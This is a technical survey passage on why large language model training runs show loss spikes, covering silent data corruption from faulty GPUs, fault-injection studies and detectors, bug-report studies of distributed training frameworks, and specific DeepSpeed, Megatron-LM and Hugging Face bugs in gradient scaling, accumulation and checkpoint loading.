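The timing of the errors also mattered. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a β2 of 0.95, one node diverged when training started from scratch, but no node did noticeably worse when training started from a healthy checkpoint taken after the learning-rate warmup. But when training started from another healthy checkpoint, with a learning rate of 0.002 and a β2 of 0.99, the loss spiked on many faulty nodes and five did worse, by up to 1.21 percent, while the healthy node trained smoothly over the same steps.

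Node 10's failures also depended on model size. The node showed no errors with the standard model (width 2,304) and trained a model of width 4,096 about as well as a healthy node did. At width 6,144, its gradients spiked and the run ended in NaN. When steps that contained a NaN were skipped, the run still diverged after about 1,500 steps. An engineer who saw only these three runs could easily conclude that the training recipe fails at scale.

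In these tests, lowering the learning rate or β2 hid the effects of defective nodes, which would go on corrupting a real training run. This makes bad hardware harder to tell from optimizer instability, because a team that sees the spikes stop after such a change will probably blame the optimizer.

### Injecting faults into matrix multiplication

Researchers can't choose where a defective chip goes wrong, so some create errors on purpose. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained Llama-style models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Their tool flipped bits in the input of a matrix-multiply instruction and restored them right afterwards.

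The effect depended on which bit they flipped. A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven bits for its digits. Flipping a digit bit changes the value by at most half. Neither these flips nor sign flips had a measurable effect on the loss. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by a factor of between 2 (lowest bit) and 2¹²⁸ (highest bit). Flips in the higher exponent bits raised the loss or produced NaN.

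Faults in the forward pass had little lasting effect on the loss. Some caused small loss spikes that disappeared immediately, and others briefly produced huge attention logits. Faults in the backward pass did more damage because they go straight into the optimizer. The gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped to values between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in some runs to infinity.

When the gradient norm is infinite, gradient clipping sets the whole gradient to zero because its scaling factor, limit / norm, becomes zero. Adam then updates the weights from momentum alone. This can happen even when every entry is finite. In fp32 the square of 10²⁰ overflows, so a single entry of that size makes the norm infinite. An infinite entry becomes NaN instead, because infinity times zero is undefined. In a data-parallel job, one large finite entry on one GPU would discard that step's work on all the others, though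 Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

Rare faults barely changed the loss. After 1,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.30 with one fault per thousand steps, 4.33 with one per hundred, 4.77 with one per ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

### Permanent defects in Megatron-LM

A worn-out chip can keep producing errors for as long as the job runs. To study such defects, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters in Megatron-LM, 7,664 times in total, and injected the patterns that the chip's own error detection had missed. In each run, one of 16 data-parallel GPUs was faulty, and the fault occurred with a fixed probability at every step.

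Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) within 1 percent of the fault-free value. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model.

| Format | Within 1% | Finished, but changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because its final perplexities varied least, but their ranking excludes crashed runs, and FP8 had the most of them. For diagnosis, however, a crash is easier to notice than a slightly worse model.

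The harmful faults produced four kinds of loss curve. In some runs the loss spiked and recovered, and in others it spiked repeatedly until it rose permanently. In a third group the loss settled too high without any NaN. In the last group the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Models from the first and last groups did worse on two language tests, although their perplexity was close to normal.

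A standard safeguard skips any step whose loss is NaN or infinite. It turned many crashes into spikes that recovered, so it can make a permanent defect look like a temporary instability. It missed errors that stayed finite, and some runs that finished were still much worse than normal.

LLM-PRISM disagrees with Altenbernd and colleagues about which faults matter most. In LLM-PRISM, errors in the forward pass were among the most harmful, while errors in the weight gradients did little damage, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs dilutes them. The results may differ because LLM-PRISM corrupted patches of a module's output, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single input bits. Either way, the shape of a spike does not reliably show where in the training step the hardware failed.

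### Faults in queries and keys

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared locations within a Transformer layer more closely. Using two models of about 130 million parameters, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values at one location in one layer, in 1 percent of steps. They measured the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between fault-free runs.

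In the forward pass, faults in the values that attention averages and in the feed-forward network caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but the jumps mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most damage by the end. Softmax turns even a badly wrong attention score into a weight between 0 and 1, so the layer's output stays a normal size. But the layer now attends to the wrong positions, and training updates it with gradients computed from that mistake.

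An engineer who investigates only the steps with loss spikes would therefore miss the forward-pass faults that do the most lasting harm. "Lasting" here means less than 1,000 steps, and the experiment does not show whether the harm would persist for a whole pre-training run.

In the backward pass, the location mattered much less than the size of the gradients. For example, a gradient of 2⁻³⁰ in bf16 has the exponent bits 01100001. Flipping the fourth bit from the left turns a 0 into a 1 and makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. If the gradient is first multiplied by 2¹⁵, its exponent becomes 01110000, and flipping the same bit makes it 65,536 times smaller, which does far less harm.

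### Catching errors before they reach the weights

Xia and colleagues built three protections on these findings:

- The software computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It measures how much each of several layers amplifies its input, and compares every GPU with the median of the others.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards, so that more bit flips shrink a gradient instead of enlarging it.

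If the fingerprints or the amplification check show a problem, the software discards the gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights. The protections slowed training by 1.65 percent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.76 percent on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, the unprotected runs ended in infinite or NaN losses, while the protected runs finished within 0.001 of the fault-free loss.

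The protections still miss many faults. Duplicate computation caught every fault in the queries and keys, but when each event corrupted only ten values, the forward checks together caught 41 to 43 percent of all forward faults. The scaling does not protect the highest exponent bit, because that bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2.

Altenbernd and colleagues look for damage in the optimizer instead. Their detector tracks R, the typical size of Adam's update in whichever group of parameters has the largest one, and flags a step when

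```
|R_t − R_(t−1)| > μ / (α · √ΔG)
```

Here μ is the average change in R during warmup, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α = 0.05 sets the sensitivity. If the gradient norm rises by 4, a change in R of more than 10 times the average raises an alarm. If it rises by 100, a change of twice the average is enough. The software then recomputes the step. This method restored the fault-free loss at all three model sizes and reduced speed by about 1 percent.

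A sudden large update can also come from the optimizer, so the alarm does not identify the cause. Recomputing the step on deterministic software is more informative, because a different result means something went wrong in the computation. But a matching result does not prove the chip is sound, because a defect can give the same wrong answer twice. Both teams switched off the injected fault during the repeat, so their tests could not show this weakness. In ByteDance's tests, the share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from 100 percent on some GPUs to one in a hundred million on others.

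Lei and colleagues' detector checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, many jobs discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass, and the detector compares fingerprints of the two results. It also tests matrix products with checksums. If C = A·B, adding up each row of C should give the same numbers as multiplying A by the row sums of B. When the checksums differ suspiciously, idle GPUs repeat part of the calculation. The system slowed production training by 0.86 percent. Comparing the repeated calculations found 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksum methods found the other six.

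Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty nodes and got frequent alarms on only one. Low precision is part of the difficulty, because ordinary rounding can look like an error. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by adding up the checksums in fp32. Software can also cause a confirmed mismatch. One of ByteDance's alarms came from a bug in the training framework that made a GPU program write outside its own memory.

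### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

With injected faults, researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the test. Real faulty nodes show what broken chips do, but researchers can borrow only a few and cannot choose where or when errors occur. The best check on the injection studies is therefore to compare their faults with those found in production.

Errors from real hardware defects only partly match those in these experiments. Lei and colleagues traced one defect to the matrix unit in a single part of a GPU. Its errors formed a regular pattern, often four wrong values in a row, which looks more like LLM-PRISM's patches than TrainSDC's randomly scattered values. In another case, the error-correcting code failed to catch a single flipped bit in GPU memory.

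Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into low-precision matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs, and matrix multiplication was the first operation to show an error on about one in six of them. On the four GPUs they tested in more detail, bf16 and fp16 multiplication worked correctly, and the errors were mainly in fp32 and fp64. Four GPUs are too few to show that defects usually spare low-precision multiplication, and the matrix-unit defect that Lei and colleagues found did affect bf16 work.

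Injected faults are also far more frequent than real ones. Injecting a fault in one step out of ten, or 100,000 wrong values at a time, is a stress test, so the studies can show which errors are dangerous but not what share of real defects would cause a spike.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

A real hardware defect can be hard to diagnose because its symptoms are inconsistent. ByteDance engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, which contained a defective GPU. Runs 1 and 2 spiked but runs 3 and 4 did not, so any remedy tried before run 3 would have seemed to work. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at different steps.

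Swapping machines can mislead in the same way. If a defective GPU causes spikes in 60 percent of runs, two runs in a row will be free of spikes about one time in six even with the GPU still in the job. Five runs in a row would be free of spikes only about 1 percent of the time, but few teams can run the job five more times.

The engineers suspected hardware because the spikes did not return at the same steps. That was a reasonable clue but not proof, since rounding differences can also move a spike in a nondeterministic job. Hardware can also cause a spike that keeps returning at the same step. The repeated spikes in K2's largest run made random errors unlikely, but a GPU with an input-dependent defect can fail every time it receives the same batch.

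A smooth loss curve does not show that the hardware is sound. Node 10, a faulty machine tested by Ma and colleagues, gave wrong values in about one of every 210 attention outputs, yet its loss matched the healthy node's in their pre-training and fine-tuning runs. In ByteDance's production cases, monitoring the loss and gradient norm would have caught only a quarter of the defective GPUs, and standard stress tests did little better. Repeating a computation, for example on other GPUs, and comparing the results bit for bit gives more direct evidence, but this works only if the training software is deterministic.

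## Studies of bug reports from distributed training frameworks

If a computation gives the same bits on several GPUs, the hardware is probably sound, but the answer may still be wrong because every GPU runs the same software. Users of DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for training large models, report problems on public GitHub issue pages, where developers discuss them. Several research teams have sorted these reports by symptom and cause.

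### Bugs that developers fixed

Yu and colleagues collected closed issues that were labeled "bug" and linked to an accepted code change. This gave them 308 bugs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality (the program runs but produces wrong output) and failures to build or install. Poor performance was less common, and hangs were the rarest.

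The most common root causes were ordinary programming mistakes: misused APIs, wrong configuration values, incorrect implementations, and missing checks, such as code that does not allow for running on one GPU. Four other causes came from the distributed design itself:

- code that puts parameters, optimizer state or memory in the wrong place
- faulty communication between nodes
- mishandled tensors after a transfer between devices
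- concurrency errors, in which one process clears data that another still needs

Nearly every root cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so the symptom alone says little about the cause.

About 48 percent of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, and 20 percent changed more than 50. The short fixes make these bugs look easier than they are, because most of the work may go into finding the line to change. About 6 percent of the bugs stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments. Yu and colleagues studied these bugs to learn what makes a cause hard to find.

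One obstacle to diagnosis is that symptoms can mislead users about the cause. In one DeepSpeed bug, the software sent fp16 data between GPUs as if it were bf16, which made gradients infinite. The user saw warnings about loss scaling in a mode that does not use it, and suspected the warning code.

Reproducing a bug can also require a lot of hardware. One error appeared only with a very large model on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and a terabyte of main memory. A user who tried to reproduce it on a smaller machine got an hour-long stall instead of the error.

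Interactions between components make bugs slower to fix as well as to find. When a custom way of dividing layers among pipeline stages crashed Colossal-AI, five developers worked on the bug for about three and a half months and changed 14 files.

### Reports that ended without a code fix

Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, examined 849 issues from the same three frameworks: 496 from DeepSpeed, 305 from Colossal-AI and 48 from Megatron-LM. They excluded issues that had a linked code change or that developers solved by changing the framework, so their sample should not overlap with Yu and colleagues'. It mostly covers problems with installing, configuring and using the frameworks.

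They judged that 45.1 percent of the issues could arise only in distributed frameworks, not in general libraries such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The share varied greatly by stage. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Stage | Issues | Only in distributed frameworks | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and importing | 210 | 2% | Mismatched versions (40%) |
| Setting up communication | 79 | 95% | Wrong launcher or environment settings (47%) |
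| Preparing data and model | 51 | 39% | Wrong API use or configuration (43%) |
| Training and evaluation | 423 | 58% | Wrong system or tool settings (26%) |
| Inference | 86 | 44% | Wrong resource or distributed settings (22%) |

Within training and evaluation, the largest group of symptoms was "unexpected performance", at 22 percent. This group includes both slow runs and numerical problems such as overflowing gradients and sudden jumps in the learning rate, and there is no separate category for loss spikes. Memory problems made up another 20 percent. Numerical instability or a badly implemented algorithm caused 11.6 percent of the issues at this stage, or about 49 reports, many of them involving mixed precision.

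Changing the version of the framework or one of its dependencies resolved 37.2 percent of the issues with a known cause. Adjusting distributed settings, communication or API calls resolved 31.9 percent, and changing the environment or launch settings resolved 10.6 percent. Only 10.1 percent needed changes to code or logic, partly because the team had already excluded issues that required changes to the framework.

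When an upgrade or rollback fixes a problem, the user learns little about the cause because a lot of code changes at once. Before reading the issues one by one, Ma, Zhan and colleagues had 1,569 closed "bug" issues without a linked code change, about five times as many as Yu and colleagues had with one. The ratio is rough because the two teams collected their data separately. Some of the issues without a linked change closed only because the reporter stopped answering. For most closed reports, then, nothing on the issue page links the problem to a particular line of code.

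### How much a symptom reveals

*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022), an older and larger study, reports how often different causes led to different symptoms. It covers 1,000 fixed bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. Of these, 514 caused crashes and 243 caused wrong behavior without a crash. The table shows six of the study's 13 causes, and the totals include rarer symptoms.

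| Cause | Crash | Wrong behavior | Build failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 94 | 40 | 3 | 152 |
| Wrong data type | 95 | 32 | 4 | 142 |
| Wrong configuration | 8 | 3 | 123 | 134 |
| Mismatched tensor shapes | 80 | 39 | 1 | 122 |
| Misused API | 60 | 36 | 7 | 118 |
| Wrong numerical computation | 11 | 21 | 1 | 34 |

The cause of a build failure is fairly easy to guess, since 123 of the 188 came from a wrong configuration. The cause of wrong behavior is harder to guess, because the most common one, incorrect algorithms, accounted for only 40 of 243 cases (16 percent). Even mismatched tensor shapes, which one would expect to crash the program, caused wrong behavior without a crash in 39 of 122 cases.

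The table's crash category is just as uninformative, but a crash usually comes with an error message, which narrows the search far more. A wrong result comes with no message, and Chen, Liang and colleagues point out that it is also hard to detect because nobody knows in advance what a trained model should output. Of the 243 bugs with wrong behavior, 154 appeared during training, where hours or days can pass before anyone notices. Random variation between runs then makes it harder to reproduce the bug or confirm a fix.

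PyTorch matters most here because DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM are built on it. It had the highest share of bugs that caused wrong behavior, 79 of 250. Many of these were in code that exports models to another format (ONNX), which pre-training does not normally use, so the share may be lower for the parts that a training run depends on.

### Faults that surface in another component

A fault in one layer of software often causes symptoms in another. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined 446 dependency bugs, which are problems in choosing, combining or maintaining the software and hardware that a deep-learning program needs. In 227 of them (50.9 percent), the symptom appeared in a different dependency from the one that introduced the bug. In 162 (36.3 percent), it appeared in a different layer, as when TensorFlow failed because of the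 installed version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs.

The people who reported these bugs rarely knew which dependency to suspect. Only 74 of the 446 reports named one. In 114 others, the faulty dependency came up only in the answers, and in the remaining 258 the reporter listed the installed versions without indicating which might be at fault.

The 50.9 percent figure is not an estimate for large training runs. Of the 446 bugs, 326 came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Nearly half appeared in TensorFlow, and 70 percent came from incompatible versions. Most of the bugs stopped the program, and only about 5 percent caused abnormal behavior such as odd accuracy values. Still, a DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM job has at least as many layers, and a wrong number can pass through them without stopping the job.

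### The time a diagnosis takes

The best figures on how long diagnosis takes come from *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 428 reports of failed training jobs on a large cloud provider's platform from May 2023 to April 2024. The jobs used 941 accelerators on average, for models averaging 73 billion parameters. Diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average, and more than 24 hours in 41.9 percent of cases. Users normally tried to fix the problem themselves before filing a report, so the average describes the harder failures.

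Logs helped in 89.9 percent of cases. They were enough in 53.9 percent, and in the other 36.0 percent engineers also needed data such as GPU utilization or network packet loss. Engineers did most of the work by hand, and there were nearly 17 gigabytes of logs per job. In a sample of 100 failures, only 55 percent of the log entries that pointed to the cause had the level "error", so searching only for that level would have missed many of them. Framework faults were a small share of the failures, but engineers found them especially hard to diagnose and often went back to an older version of the framework until a fix was ready.

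We can learn little about loss spikes from these figures. The platform sorted its failures into crashes (57.5 percent), failed launches (21.3 percent), hangs or slowdowns (16.6 percent) and others (4.7 percent), and none of these categories describes a run that continues with a bad loss. Finding the cause of a spike could well take longer, since software that computes a wrong gradient would not normally log it, but nobody has published an average time.

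Faults that show up late also use the most GPU time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft study of 400 failed programs on a deep-learning platform, in which failures during model evaluation were 24 percent of the total but used 81 percent of the GPU time.

### Why the reports give no rate for loss spikes

The samples provide little information about Megatron-LM in particular. With nine bugs, one more or one fewer changes any percentage by about 11 points, and even 48 issues are few when spread over more than thirty kinds of symptom. Requiring both a label and a linked code change evidently excludes many bugs, so the small number does not show that Megatron-LM has few. In *TTrace*, Jiang and colleagues found 11 silent bugs on the issue pages of Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine alone, more than the nine Megatron-LM bugs of every kind in Yu and colleagues' sample.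 *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added 300 reports from three training systems, but it also included only reports with a corresponding fix.

Studies of bug reports also miss problems that nobody notices or reports. A crash forces the user to act, but a run with slightly wrong gradients may finish and produce a model that is worse than it should be. Even a visible loss spike may never become a bug report if the team ignores it or blames the data or the optimizer.

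Wen and colleagues looked for faults before users could report them. At Amazon, they checked 13 pairings of a framework with a newly released model and found 61 problems in two months. Of these, 32 (52 percent) were silent, compared with 24.3 percent in Chen, Liang and colleagues' sample. The two shares are not directly comparable, because new models have had little testing and checks built to catch silent faults will find more of them. But the gap is consistent with users reporting crashes more readily than wrong numbers.

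The larger difficulty is that all of these studies start from faults or failed jobs rather than from loss spikes. Yu and colleagues could count how many fixed bugs caused crashes, but an engineer with a loss spike needs to know how many spikes come from bugs. Suppose 5 of 300 fixed bugs had each caused one spike. Those bugs would account for half of all spikes if there were 10 in total, but only 0.05% if there were 10,000. The number of spikes across all training runs is unknown but large. The K2 team counted over 1,300 across its six K2-Horizon models, more than the total number of reports in the two studies of DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI.

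An estimate would have to start from a sample of spikes and trace each one to its cause. None of these teams did that.

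## Framework faults traced from symptom to cause

Individual faults that developers traced back to the code show how a wrong line turns into a symptom somewhere else, which bug counts do not. The faults below come from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and the tools around them, and they fall into six groups.

### No rank holds the whole tensor

A model's embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Under tensor parallelism, each rank holds a block of rows. To look up a batch of tokens, a rank masks the tokens whose rows it lacks, fetches the rows for the others, and writes zeros in the masked positions. An all-reduce then sums the ranks' results. Every token should get its vector from exactly one rank.

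An older version of Megatron-LM computed this mask wrongly, so some tokens got the wrong vectors. The output had the right shape, and no rank held the full table needed to check its values. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug for *TTrace* and compared it with a correct run. The two runs' losses and gradient norms stayed close for thousands of steps, and the losses differed by 3 percent only after about 4,000. Those steps took the correct version 6 hours and 40 minutes on a single GPU.

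The error was on the order of 100 times the rounding error of bf16 where it arose, or tens of percent of the activations, but it shrank in the later layers, which were correct. A model can probably also learn to work with a wrong vector, as long as the same token always gets the same one.

Of the 14 silent bugs in *TTrace*, 12 involve how ranks divide or combine their work. In one, the code split the pipeline into stages incorrectly, so the ranks trained a different model from the one the user specified. In another, the ranks did not synchronize their layer-normalization weights. The other two bugs are in code that recomputes activations during the backward pass.

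Layers that tensor parallelism doesn't split can also cause faults. Layer-normalization weights are so small that each rank keeps a full copy, and the copies must stay identical. During BLOOM's training, DeepSpeed's bf16 optimizer clipped the gradients of these unsplit layers on the first GPU only. Adam would have compensated for a constant difference in scale, but the clipping factor changes with each step's gradient norm, so the copies drifted apart. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) reports that the loss and accuracy looked normal. The drift matters once someone merges the copies into one checkpoint. The BLOOM team noticed it after ten days, while investigating another error, and published figures for the repair time range from 4 to 12 days.

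Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model with four tensor-parallel ranks. Merging the drifted weights raised the validation loss by 1.1 percent after 2,000 steps and by 3.1 percent after 4,000, and BLOOM trained for much longer.

The gradient norm is harder to compute when some layers are split across ranks and others are not, because the ranks must add up their squares for split layers but count each unsplit layer only once. Suppose four ranks each hold squares of 0.16 from split layers and the same 0.36 from unsplit ones. The correct norm is √(4 × 0.16 + 0.36) = 1.0. Adding all the squares across ranks gives 1.44, and using only one rank's squares gives 0.72. DeepSpeed once used a single flag for groups that mixed both kinds of layer, so the flag could not be right for both. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm*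 identifies this error as the cause of convergence problems that appeared when users changed the number of tensor-parallel ranks.

### Two pieces of code handle the same operation

When several ranks each compute part of a gradient, one all-reduce sums the parts into the complete gradient. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that Wen and colleagues tested at Amazon, the gradients of the query-normalization weights went through two all-reduces. The first left the complete gradient G on all eight tensor-parallel ranks, and the second added those eight copies together, giving 8G. The bug would have had no effect on one rank and would have doubled the gradient on two.

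The loss still fell as usual, because a constant factor on the gradients nearly cancels out in Adam. With both m̂ and √v̂ 8 times too large, the update becomes:

```
update = α · 8m̂ / (8√v̂ + ε) = α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/8)
```

The only effect is to divide ε by 8. With an original ε of 10⁻⁸, this increases the update by 0.009 percent when √v̂ is 10⁻⁴ and by 78 percent when √v̂ is 10⁻⁸, so it matters only for parameters with extremely small gradients.

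Gradient clipping weakens the cancellation. If these weights contribute 0.1 to the gradient norm and the rest of the model contributes 0.9, the norm is 0.91, which is below a clipping limit of 1.0. The error raises the weights' contribution to 0.8 and the norm to 1.20, so clipping shrinks the gradients of every layer by 17 percent in that step.

The cancellation also fails when the factor changes during a run, for instance when a team resumes from a checkpoint with a new version of the framework. Then m catches up with the larger gradients within a few dozen steps, but v takes much longer. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes 8 times too large, Adam's update peaks after about 20 steps at nearly five times its normal size when β2 is 0.999. With β2 = 0.95, the peak is only 11 percent above normal. The bug can therefore disrupt a run that picks it up halfway, even if it goes unnoticed in runs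 that had it from the start.

Dividing gradients by a very large factor can also matter if it makes them too small. In fp16 training, one piece of code multiplies the loss by a scale factor and another divides the gradients by it. In bf16 training with ZeRO turned off (stage 0), DeepSpeed skipped the multiplication but still divided by 65,536. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* removed the division. Under Adam, the error is equivalent to raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.00066. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.0001 would move by 13 percent of the learning rate per step, and one with a gradient of 0.000001 by 0.15 percent. The same fix corrected a second bug, in which DeepSpeed did not reset the gradients after an update, so each step's gradient also contained those of earlier steps.

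Two correct functions can also run in the wrong order. Many jobs use gradient accumulation, in which each rank adds up the gradients of several microbatches before the optimizer takes a step. In one DeepSpeed configuration (bf16 weights, fp32 accumulation, ZeRO stage 1), the code ran the all-reduce before adding the last microbatch's gradient to the buffer. Each rank's buffer then held the earlier microbatches' gradients averaged over all ranks, plus the last microbatch's gradient from that rank alone. Since each rank under ZeRO updates its own share of the parameters, the last microbatch's contribution to each parameter came from a single rank's text.

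DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* tests for the leak on two GPUs with a 64-million-parameter model. Two runs used the same data, seed and total batch size, but one split each rank's share of the batch into 16 microbatches and the other into 4, so their losses should have matched up to rounding. After ten steps the losses were 6.896 and 6.999, a gap of 0.103, compared with 0.0002 without DeepSpeed. At step 5 the gradient norm was 1.35 in one run and 17.0 in the other. After the fix, which swaps the order of two calls, the norms at that step were 2.62 and 2.46.

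An engineer who saw a gradient norm of 17 in a single run would probably suspect the learning rate or the batch. Comparing microbatch sizes revealed the bug, because the microbatch size should not affect the result but did. The test was short and used a tiny model, so it does not show how a long run would respond.

DeepSpeed has lost or misscaled gradients between microbatches in other ways:

- With optimizer state in CPU memory, it copied the gradient of the first microbatch and dropped the rest, which made the gradient norm too small. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* traces this to an earlier change to the same code.
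- With the same option and several backward passes per step, it could keep only the last one, as DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* explains.
- When a loss combined outputs from DeepSpeed's wrapper and from the model inside it, the code divided only the wrapper's part of the gradient by the number of microbatches. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrected this.

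Dropping microbatches leaves a valid gradient from a smaller batch, so the loss would still fall, with more noise.

### Averages of averages

Suppose one rank has 100 tokens that count toward the loss, with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average of 1.0. Averaging the two ranks' averages gives 1.5, while averaging over all tokens gives (200 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.1.

PyTorch's data-parallel module averages gradients over ranks, so a script that averages the loss on each rank optimizes the mean of the per-rank means, not the mean over all counted tokens. *Loss Reduction in Distributed Training* derives a weight of 1/(W·N) for each token on a rank with N counted tokens, where W is the number of ranks. If one rank has nine times as many counted tokens as another, each of its tokens counts one-ninth as much. The two means agree when every rank has the same number of counted tokens,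 as in pre-training on full-length sequences with no masking. They differ in fine-tuning on conversations, where the loss counts only the replies, and in pre-training runs that mask part of the text, as the OLMo team did with repeated n-grams.

Uneven token counts across ranks can produce what looks like a loss spike. If seven ranks have 1,000 tokens each with a loss of 1.5, and an eighth has ten hard tokens with a loss of 8, the average over ranks is 2.31 and the average over tokens is 1.51. Averaging over ranks also gives the ten tokens an eighth of the weight in the gradient. The batch would look like bad data, although the ten tokens have that much influence because of the averaging.

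The best-known case is from October 2024, when users found that the Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library gave different losses with gradient accumulation on and off. Accumulation should give the same result as one large batch. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the library averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the averages. The fix adds up the token losses and divides once by the total number of tokens. Daniel and Michael, who had worked on the problem at the software company Unsloth, warned in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) that it also affected runs on several GPUs.

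That first fix did not cover the average across GPUs, and a user soon pointed out that data-parallel training still had the same problem (sbwww, in *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*). Megatron-LM had two silent bugs of this type, one under data parallelism and one under context parallelism. Wu (2026) corrected the scaling in NVIDIA's NeMo RL, where the scaling had to account for both microbatches and context parallelism. The remaining risk is in users' own code. A custom loss function must accept the token count, or the Trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead (Hugging Face, *Transformers documentation*).

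A correct fix requires two changes. Each rank must divide its summed loss by the token count of all ranks, and the all-reduce must add the gradients instead of averaging them. With only the first change, every gradient is too small by a factor of W, the number of ranks, and Adam hides most of that error too. The logged loss may be normalized in yet another way. NVIDIA's *Megatron utils* describes a helper function that averages losses across ranks without taking their token counts as input.

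### Weights that cannot move

Some memory-saving options drop the optimizer's 32-bit copy of the weights. Wen and colleagues tested a configuration in which AdamW updated bf16 weights in place at a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92 percent kept exactly the same value, but the loss looked normal.

bf16 has 8 significant binary digits, so its values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. An update has to exceed half that distance, or the result rounds back to the old weight. Between 2⁻⁹ (0.00195) and 2⁻⁸, half the spacing is 0.0000076. If updates are no larger than the learning rate of 0.000005, weights above about 0.002 cannot move. Repeating the update doesn't help, because the weight rounds back each time.

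The table applies the same rule to other learning rates. The last column assumes normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Learning rate | Weights above this size cannot move | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.031 | 12% |
| 0.00006 | 0.016 | 43% |
| 0.000005 | 0.002 | 92% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.00024 | 99% |

The 92 percent in the third row matches Wen and colleagues' measurement, though partly by luck, since trained weights are not exactly normally distributed and Adam's updates vary in size. The rule also shows why the option can seem safe. PyTorch's *Enhancing Multimodal Training and Memory Efficiency with DeepSpeed* calls the 32-bit copy technically safer but reports that many workloads converge stably without it. At a learning rate of 0.0001, most weights can still move. More of them freeze as the learning rate decays, but the loss curve is expected to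 flatten at that point anyway, so the fault is easy to miss.

Other bugs stop updates altogether. One of the ZeRO bugs described in *TTrace* left parameters without any update. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report a bug in PyTorch's just-in-time compiler that stopped the model from updating if one iteration ran a forward pass without a backward pass. The compiler lacked a check that would have made it recompile the code.

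In fp16, attention can overflow because of the order in which it computes q·k/√d. The usual code multiplies the vectors first and divides afterwards. If q·k is 100,000 and √d is 8, the result should be 12,500, but the product exceeds fp16's maximum of 65,504 and becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by 8 still gives infinity. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) describes a proposal from the 104-billion-parameter runs before BLOOM to scale q and k before multiplying them. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so checking the code for mathematical errors would not find the problem.

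### State that changes between saving and loading

Checkpoint code converts weights between formats, and errors can go unnoticed because most weights look like any other array of numbers. When Wen and colleagues loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the loading code transposed one matrix (swapped its rows and columns) in each of the 32 experts. Because the matrices are square, their shapes stayed the same and the code raised no error. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. The starting loss was worse than the 12.2 a model would get by assigning equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 200,000.

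The loss then fell, and the run passed the team's tests for stable training. Someone who knew the expected starting loss would have spotted the fault at once. With unfamiliar data, a high starting loss is easier to explain away, though a starting loss of 17 should still be a warning.

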